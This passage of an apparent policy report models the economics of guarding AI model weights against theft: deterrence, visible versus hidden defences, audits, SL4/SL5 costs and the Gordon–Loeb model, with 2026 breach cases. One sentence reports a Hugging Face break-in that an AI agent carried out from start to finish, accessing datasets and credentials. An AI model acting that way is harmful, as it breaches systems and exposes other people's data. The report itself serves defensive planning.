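| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 14 | 83% | 69 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 67% | 44 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 22 | 33% | 11 | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |

The owner gains most from visible defences when attack is fairly weak. The gain peaks at about 11% of the property's value, when θa is about 0.26. An owner could then pay up to that much more for a defence that thieves can see than for an equally strong hidden one.

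At θa = 1, visibility makes no difference. Above that, the owner gains a little by letting the attacker see that it guards lightly. At θa = 2, the owner cuts its guarding from 22 to 12.5, and the attacker responds by cutting its spending from 22 to about 19. The owner loses more of its property but saves more than that on guarding. The net gain is never more than about 2% of the property's value.

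Strong guarding can be poor value if the thief doesn't know about it. Suppose θ is 0.5, a is 1, and the thief expects the owner to spend 22, the usual amount when guarding is hidden. If the owner secretly spends 50, the thief still spends 22 on an attack and has an 18% chance of success. Guarding and average losses then cost the owner 68. If the thief had known about the guarding, it would have deterred the attack, and the owner's total cost would have been 50.

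### Who gains from visible guarding

For model weights, the calculation must include the developer's loss λ. The same steps then give p = λ/(λ + θa) and h = λ²nθa/(λ + θa)². The next table uses this adaptation with n = 100, λ = 0.2 and society's loss Λ = 1. In every case the developer chooses the amount of guarding that is best for itself, and the costs include guarding and average losses from theft.

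| θa | Cost to the developer, hidden | Cost to the developer, visible | Cost to society, hidden | Cost to society, visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 5 | 23.2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 10 | 37.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 15 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 18.4 | 18 | 75.5 | 82 |

At θa = 0.1, visible guarding saves the developer only about 1 but saves society almost 28. The developer's gain may be too small for it to bother proving how good its security is, so a government could do a lot of good by requiring proof.

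At θa = 0.5, society is worse off when thieves can see the guarding. Deterring them would cost more than the developer is willing to pay, so when its guarding is visible, it does best by guarding very little. A rule requiring developers to reveal their level of security should therefore also set a minimum.

### Defences that last

Defences deter a thief only if the thief believes they will still be there on the day of the attack. Outsiders can see a guarded building, and its owner can't quickly take it down. An isolated network is harder to see, but the people who build and use it know about it, and reconnecting it would be a large project. Monitoring works partly because intruders don't know what will set off an alarm, so a developer has good reason to hide it. Staff rules are the easiest to relax, since a manager can suspend one in a busy week without outsiders noticing.

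Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, took both kinds of measure after two break-ins in October 2026. The company temporarily switched off some of the tools customers use to upload and download datasets, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra protection, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). A patient thief can wait until the tools are switched back on, but the isolated environment may last much longer.

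Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, works out how long fortifications must last to keep the peace. Two states dispute a territory worth 100. If they go to war, each spends 25 trying to win, so together they spend half of what it is worth. They could instead divide the territory equally and promise not to attack, but each will believe the other's promise only if the other wouldn't gain by breaking it.

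Fortifications can make the promise believable. Suppose counterattacks are ineffective and it takes two units of fortification to offset each unit of attack. If each state spends about 17 on fortifying its border, an attacker could expect to have at most 50 left after paying for the attack, which is what its half is already worth. Together the fortifications cost 34, less than the 50 that a war would cost. If it took three units to offset each unit of attack, the fortifications would cost 51 and the states would do better to fight. Fortifying is the better choice only when it takes fewer than about 2.9 units.

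These figures assume the fortifications last forever. If they wear out or become obsolete, the states have to keep paying for new ones. Grossman finds that even when attack has no advantage over fortification, each set has to last about eight years, assuming next year's costs count 90% as much as today's.

Few software defences stay effective for eight years, particularly if attackers wear them down as Bono expects, although a secure building might. AI models become outdated much sooner, but a developer can keep each new model in the same building, so a defence that lasts longer than any one model is still worth having.

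Grossman also shows that states can sometimes keep the peace without fortifications. If they could fight again at least every four years or so, a state that broke its promise of peace would hold the territory only briefly and then face repeated wars. The threat of repeated war works less well for protecting weights, because the victim may not notice the breach and a counterattack can't recover a stolen copy.

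In the model, both states know how effective each other's attacks and defences are. Grossman notes that real states have sometimes gone to war because they were too optimistic about winning. A thief who underestimates hidden defences makes the same mistake, and the resulting attack may harm the developer as well as the thief.

### Publishing and auditing

A developer can make hidden defences visible by publishing them, but a detailed description may help a thief get past them. Suppose θa is 0.2 and the owner bears the whole loss from a theft. As before, the owner is left with 69 if it keeps its guarding hidden. If publication lets the thief see the guarding but also raises θa, the owner still gains as long as θa stays below about 0.31, a rise of about half. If θa starts at 0.5, publication is worthwhile only if it raises θa by less than an eighth of its value.

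A developer should publish only enough about its security to convince a thief that an attack isn't worthwhile. The thief has to know that the defences are strong, but not how each one works. RAND's security levels suit this purpose because a developer can use them to say what kind of attacker it is protected against without revealing its specific defences.

A thief has little reason to believe a developer that says its security is strong, however, because a developer with weak security would want to say the same. An outside auditor could make the claim believable. In the invented game at the start, the thief gained 15 on average by attacking weak guarding and lost 3 by attacking strong guarding, so it will stay away only if it thinks there is more than a five in six chance that the guarding is strong.

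Now suppose there are many developers and half of them are strongly guarded. Without audits, the thief can't tell which ones are, and it attacks them all because it gains 6 on average from each attack. If auditors pass every strongly guarded developer and one in ten of the weakly guarded ones, about 91% of those that pass are strongly guarded, so the thief doesn't attack any developer that passes. But if auditors pass more than one in five of the weakly guarded developers, a pass no longer deters the thief.

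Publishing audit results can also do harm, by showing the thief which developers are weak. If nine developers in ten are strong, the thief would lose 1.2 on average by attacking at random, so without the results it attacks nobody. Auditors could reduce this danger by giving developers that fail time to fix their defences before announcing the results.

The same rating can also deter some thieves and encourage others. Faisal reported a disputed rating of about SL3 for OpenAI and Anthropic. A criminal gang that believed this rating might give up, but it might encourage a foreign intelligence agency. The agency would probably learn less from the rating than the gang would, because it can investigate the companies' defences itself. There appears to be no study of whether audits or published ratings have deterred anyone from stealing weights.

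### What the lack of confirmed thefts shows

If full deterrence were working, nobody would steal any weights, and the public record is largely consistent with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and RAND's cases involving Meta and Mistral were leaks rather than thefts.

The closest later case appears to be at Fireworks, which discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials. On 24 October, an intruder reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 9 November, Fireworks confirmed that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of customers (*Nvidia-Backed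 Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, Claims Journal, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), describes the models as incomplete weights.

This shows that intruders can reach weights at an AI company, but most of the debate is about a different kind of theft. Fireworks runs other companies' models, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the intruders got a complete copy of a leading model.

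In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent accessed internal datasets and several credentials, according to OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which doesn't mention stolen weights.

Deterrence would explain why there are no confirmed thefts from leading developers. Azuma similarly infers deterrence among countries from the fact that all of them spend on defence and few spend on attack. The inference is safer for countries, because a government notices when a foreign army occupies its land, while a developer may not notice that its weights have been copied.

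Deterrence is also more plausible for criminals than for states, since Anthropic says its security isn't good enough to stop state attackers. If thieves can't see the guarding, an owner's record of no thefts may be partly luck. At θa = 0.2, hidden guarding gives an owner who bears the whole loss an 83% chance of avoiding theft. Five such owners, each facing a separate thief, would all avoid theft about 40% of the time.

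Thieves may also have had little interest in the weights because they had easier ways to get what they wanted. In September 2026 American security agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms evidently wanted these abilities and got at least some of them without the weights.

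The criminals who broke into Fireworks seem to have wanted access to AI models rather than the weights. 杨 describes the attack as "LLMjacking", in which hackers steal such access and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. 林 cites research by Google and its security firm Mandiant that found fraudulent charges of up to $100,000 a day. Such criminals probably find stolen access more useful than stolen weights, which they would have to run at their own expense.

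The remaining explanation is that thefts have happened and the public doesn't know. Fireworks first reported no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets, 林 writes, and took a month to correct this. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, adds that an intruder with Fireworks' valid credentials read driver's licence data belonging to Uber without setting off Uber's alerts. A spy who used a real employee's login to copy weights might be just as hard to notice.

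A theft becomes public only if the developer notices the break-in, confirms that the weights were taken and then announces it. If the chances of these steps were one in two, one in two and one in five, only 5% of thefts would become public.

| What really happened (invented example) | Chance of no confirmed thefts | What it would mean for guarding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarding deterred every thief | 100% | Keep guarding at least this well |
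| Thieves preferred other routes | 100% | Prepare for those routes to close |
| Thieves made nine successful thefts | 63% | Current guarding is too weak to stop thieves |

Someone who started out thinking the three explanations equally likely should still put the chance of hidden thefts at 24%, down from 33%. If half of all thefts became public, the chance that all nine would stay secret would be 0.2%, and the lack of confirmed cases would almost rule out hidden thefts. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about guarding from the record until they know how good developers are at detecting thefts and how willing they are to disclose them.

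Developers could learn more by keeping a decoy next to the real weights and watching whether anyone copies it. If nine thieves each took one of the two files at random, the chance that none took the decoy would be one in 512. An untouched decoy would therefore be good evidence against a long run of hidden thefts, provided its alarm worked and the thieves couldn't tell the files apart.

An absence of thefts would not show whether thieves were deterred or uninterested. Comparing developers with similar models but different security would help. If security deters thieves, they would target the less secure developers, whereas thieves who don't want weights would leave both groups alone.

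## What the models imply in dollars

The formulas give spending on guarding as a share of an AI model's value. Turning that share into a budget requires estimates of the model's value and the losses from a theft. Developers' current spending is a useful comparison, though the clearest public figures are about staff rather than money.

### What developers spend now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing severe risks, estimated that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, reported an actual share of 5.2%. That figure includes "security-adjacent" roles, and Anthropic's security programme also protects customer data and other secrets, so the share protecting model weights must be smaller.

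By July 2026 the expectation was gone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) doesn't specify a share of staff for security, but it commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite by the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection. The missing number therefore doesn't show that the company cut its security staff, but it leaves outsiders with one less figure to hold the company to.

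A staffing share gives only a rough idea of cost. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees who each cost it $1 million a year, including stock and overheads. If 5.2% of them work on security, those 260 people cost $260 million a year. At 10%, the cost is $500 million. Secure buildings, special hardware and outside testers would be extra.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a much larger temporary effort. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated in some researchers and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

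If each of those engineers cost $1 million a year and was away for three months, their pay for that time came to $37.5 million. Pausing the features could easily have cost more. If they would have brought in $100 million a month, a three-month pause cost $300 million, eight times the pay. Neither amount would appear in an ordinary security budget.

Anthropic can afford more than the invented $260 million budget. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October 2026 stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. The budget would be 0.2% of that cash.

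Skilled people and time may be scarcer than money. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of some ambitious security research by 15 May 2026. It moved the date to 30 September to free resources for more basic improvements across the company.

### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Neither level appears to have a published dollar estimate. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget. RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate security would need investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". AI Lab Watch calls SL5 very costly, mainly because it would slow development, but bases this on conversations with security people rather than a costed plan.

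A plan for SL5 with cost estimates would be hard to write. IFP, an American think tank, divides the work into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, and notes that a leading AI company may have billions of lines of code to secure. Several companies could share the cost of a secure chip, but each would have to secure its own code.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* comes closest to a design that someone could price. It describes data centers for running finished models, with data diodes, which let information through in only one direction, and mathematically verified links between separate parts of the system. RAND thinks developers could build these data centers now with proven technology. But the software would be fixed, and connections and physical access would be tightly limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and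 pilot projects. Their price would be a poor guide to the cost of SL5 for a company whose researchers change their code every day.

Even with enough money, a lab may not reach SL5 in time. In its May 2026 roadmap, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks, on which SL5 depends, would be feasible within one to two years. It also thought it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and set July 2027 as the target for its broad programme of security improvements. If both dates hold, the model most worth guarding could arrive before the programme is finished.

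The cost depends partly on when developers start. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is first built, and that some are impossible to add later. If a set of features would cost $1 billion during construction and $3 billion afterwards, including them from the start is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is more than one in three. Companies are planning hundreds of billions of dollars of construction a year, so waiting for a precise estimate of SL5's cost could be expensive.

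Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt SL4 once AI can automate research, but says it cannot promise to do so alone. It does promise that, if it clearly leads the field, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong safety case. Delay would hurt its competitive position least in that situation, because no rival would be about to overtake it.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists who advise ordinary companies on security budgets often start from a different model. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm protecting one set of information. L is the loss from a successful attack, already reduced to allow for the chance that nobody attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Spending z on security lowers that chance to S. The firm chooses z to maximise

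(v − S)L − z

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. It should stop when one more dollar of security saves only one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a breach would cost $10 million and has a 40% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $4 million. Suppose also that spending z million dollars on security cuts the chance to 0.4/(1 + z). The firm does best to spend $1 million, which halves the chance of a breach to 20%. Its expected total cost falls from $4 million to $3 million, made up of $1 million for security and $2 million in expected losses.

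The firm in this example spends 25% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the result to many more families. Maryland Smith Research (2026), a publication of the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, still offers 37% as a benchmark for executives.

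The limit holds if each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a proportion than the dollar before it. At the best level of spending, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar out of a remaining expected loss of SL, so it cuts the risk by a proportion 1/(SL). Every earlier dollar did at least as well, which means that

v ≥ S × e^(z/SL), and so z ≤ SL × ln(v/S)

The right-hand side is largest when S is v/e, and there it equals vL/e.

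Some security programmes don't meet this condition, because each later dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose the expected loss is 100 and spending z leaves a share (1 − z/100)² of the risk. The firm should then spend 50, which removes three quarters of the risk and brings its total cost to 75. If instead every dollar removes the same amount of risk and spending 90 removes all of it, the firm should spend the full 90. Researchers have published counterexamples in which the best amount to spend is 50% of the expected loss and, with slightly looser assumptions, almost 100%.

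SL5 could well be a programme of this kind. If a developer removes nine of a network's ten outside connections, the network is still connected, and removing the tenth may improve security more than removing the first nine. A developer that stopped spending at 37% of its expected loss might pay for most of an isolated network and get little protection from it.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may cost too much. This resembles tolerated predation. But they assume that the attacker never reacts to the defences. That is reasonable for a virus that tries every computer it can reach, but much less so for a foreign agency planning a particular theft.

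### One case worked both ways

This example uses a hypothetical AI model worth $20 billion. A theft would cost its developer $4 billion (λ = 0.2), cost society as a whole $20 billion (Λ = 1) and bring the thief $10 billion (a = 0.5). All spending figures below cover the period in which the model earns its $20 billion.

In the adapted model, the result depends heavily on θ, the effectiveness of attack. If θ is 1, deterring the thief costs $10 billion. Society would pay that, but the developer would spend $0.4 billion and accept an 80% chance of theft. If θ is 0.1, deterrence costs $1 billion, and both would pay it.

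The Gordon–Loeb model can use the same contest function if the developer treats the thief's spending as fixed. Suppose each year the developer finds out what the thief spent, assumes the thief will spend the same again and picks the best response. The developer's budget then settles at the amount the earlier formulas gave for hidden guarding. The next table compares the two approaches, in billions of dollars.

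| θ | How the budget is set | Spent on guarding | Chance of no theft | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Developer treats the thief's spending as fixed | 0.82 | 29% | 3.67 | 15.1 |
| 1 | Developer predicts the thief's reaction | 0.4 | 20% | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 1 | Society chooses | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | Developer treats the thief's spending as fixed | 0.64 | 80% | 1.44 | 4.64 |
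| 0.1 | Developer or society predicts the reaction | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

When θ is 1, a developer that ignores the thief's reaction spends about twice the amount that is best for itself, though society ends up slightly better off. The extra guarding leads the thief to raise its spending from $1.6 billion to about $2 billion.

When θ is 0.1, the same mistake makes the developer spend too little. It accepts a one-in-five chance of theft when another $0.36 billion would have made the thief give up. It also could not maintain full deterrence, because it would cut its budget after a year without attacks.

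Without protection, the developer can expect a theft that would cost it $4 billion, so the 37% limit is $1.47 billion. If θ is 0.2, deterrence costs $2 billion, which is the optimal amount to spend under the adapted model but is above the limit. A developer that stopped at the limit would face a 14% chance of theft. Its own total cost would be only about $0.04 billion higher, a difference it could go years without noticing, but society's would be $4.3 billion instead of $2 billion.

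For comparison with the real figures, $0.4 billion lies between the costs of the invented company's 5.2% and 10% staffing shares. This match doesn't show that current budgets are about right, because it depends on invented salaries and an invented model. The $10 billion that society would spend is 25 times as much, but still less than 8% of the cash Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic.

### Which input matters most

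The next table starts from the θ = 1 case, in which the developer spends $0.4 billion and society would spend $10 billion. Each row halves or doubles one input and holds the others fixed. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Input | Developer, if halved | Society, if halved | Developer, if doubled | Society, if doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the model, n | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 20 |
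| Developer's loss, λ | 0.1 | 10 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Society's loss, Λ | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Thief's gain, a, or effectiveness of attack, θ | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |

For the developer, λ affects the budget most because the formula squares it. A company that decides a theft would cost it 40% of the model's value, rather than 20%, should spend four times as much. It can at least use its own accounts to investigate how many customers would leave and how much of its lead it would lose.

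If a theft does half as much harm to society as assumed, the best budget falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, and the chance of theft rises to 50%. If it does twice as much harm, the best budget stays at $10 billion, because that already deters the thief. People who disagree about whether a theft would be very bad or catastrophic could therefore agree on this budget. They could not agree if θ were 2, because doubling the harm would then raise the best budget from $5 billion to $20 billion.

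The effectiveness of attack, θ, has a smaller effect in the table, but the table only halves and doubles it, and RAND's experts disagreed so widely that the real uncertainty is larger. If θ could be anything from 0.1 to 10, the developer's best budget could be anything from $40 million to $2 billion.

Society would spend $1 billion whether θ is 0.1 or 10. That is enough to deter the thief at 0.1, but at 10 it gives only a one in ten chance of avoiding theft, and spending more isn't worthwhile. If society believed θ was 1, it would spend $10 billion. It would waste $9 billion of that if θ were really 0.1. If θ were really 10, theft would still be 68% likely, and the total cost would be about $24 billion, more than the $20 billion lost by not guarding the model at all.

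Research to estimate θ is therefore likely to be worth its cost, though a developer that cares only about its own losses will value the estimate much less than society does.

### When delay costs more than security

The amounts so far leave out research time. Suppose the $20 billion model earns its value evenly over a year before a better one replaces it. If a security measure delays its release by a week and the developer never recovers those earnings, the delay costs $385 million, almost as much as the developer's $400 million guarding budget.

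Stopping work after a suspected break-in is expensive too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain and recover from an attack. If a company pays $10 billion a year for a group of data centres, shutting them down costs it about $27 million a day. A security team with only a vague suspicion will find it hard to ask for a shutdown.

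The adapted model can include delay by raising the price of guarding. Let k be the full cost of each dollar spent on guarding, including lost research. When it isn't worth deterring the thief, the developer's best direct spending becomes

h = λ²n/(4θak²)

Suppose each dollar spent on guarding also causes $4 of delay, so that k is 5. With θ at 1, the developer's direct spending falls from $400 million to $16 million, which causes $64 million in delay, and its chance of avoiding theft falls from 20% to 4%. Society would also give up on deterrence, cutting its direct spending from $10 billion to $0.4 billion and accepting $1.6 billion in delay, for a 20% chance of avoiding theft.

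No other change considered here reduces society's budget as sharply. A k of 5 would support Brundage's view that lost research matters more than the direct cost, but nobody has published a good estimate of k. Anthropic added extra reviews for changes to its most sensitive code, had Claude help with routine ones, and judged that this did not significantly slow its engineers. This is somewhat encouraging, but it is the company's own assessment of a fairly mild measure, so we can learn little from it about isolated networks.

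Better tools could be worth more than a bigger budget. If they cut the cost of delay from four dollars to one for each dollar spent on guarding, so that k is 2, the best level of direct spending for society would be $2.5 billion, which would give an even chance of avoiding theft. Society's total cost would fall from $18 billion to $15 billion. The developer would save only about $0.1 billion, so it might not build the tools.

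People disagree about whether society should count delay as a loss at all. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. Such a company will value research time very highly. But Anthropic also wrote in August 2026 that the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its work. If slower progress is good for everyone else, much of a developer's lost time is no loss to society, and society's k is close to 1 or even below it. The larger budgets would then be right for society, though the developer would still have no reason of its own to choose them.

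### Why a fixed percentage is a poor target

A government or a board might prefer a simple rule, such as spending 2% of revenue on security, but this can be far less than society would choose. In the worked case, if revenue equals the model's value and θ is 1, the developer would choose 2% and society would choose 50%. When θ is 0.1, both would choose 5%.

The right percentage can rise or fall as security improves, so a fixed percentage would miss these changes. If a redesign lowers θ from 1 to 0.1, the developer should raise its spending from $0.4 billion to $1 billion, because deterrence has become affordable. If a redesign lowers θ from 0.2 to 0.1, the developer should cut its spending from $2 billion to $1 billion.

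Revenue is also a bad measure of the harm a theft could do. A model that a company uses only for its own research brings in no sales, so a security budget set as a percentage of its revenue would be zero, even though it may be the model a rival state most wants to steal. The same rule would give a large budget to a popular but unremarkable chatbot.

Computing costs track a model's abilities a little better, but much of the spending goes on serving customers. A security spending target of one per cent of Anthropic's reported computing commitments would be $8 billion. If the company doubled its computing power to serve twice as many people with the same model, the target would double too. Having more buildings to guard would justify some extra spending, but a stolen copy would do no more harm. If better methods halved the cost of training, a target based on training costs would also halve,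 even though the weights would be just as dangerous.

The share of staff who work on security has similar faults. If the invented company with 260 security staff hired 5,000 salespeople, its share would fall from 5.2% to 2.6%, but its defences would be no weaker. It could also raise the share by counting engineers with loosely related jobs as security staff. AI makes the share harder to interpret, because a small team with many AI agents may now do the work of a much larger one.

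A share of staff below the old 5–10% range could still serve as a warning sign. If a developer had 1% of its staff on security and claimed to meet ASL-3, it would need to explain how. Even a developer within the range, at 5.2%, would still have to show which attackers its defences can stop.
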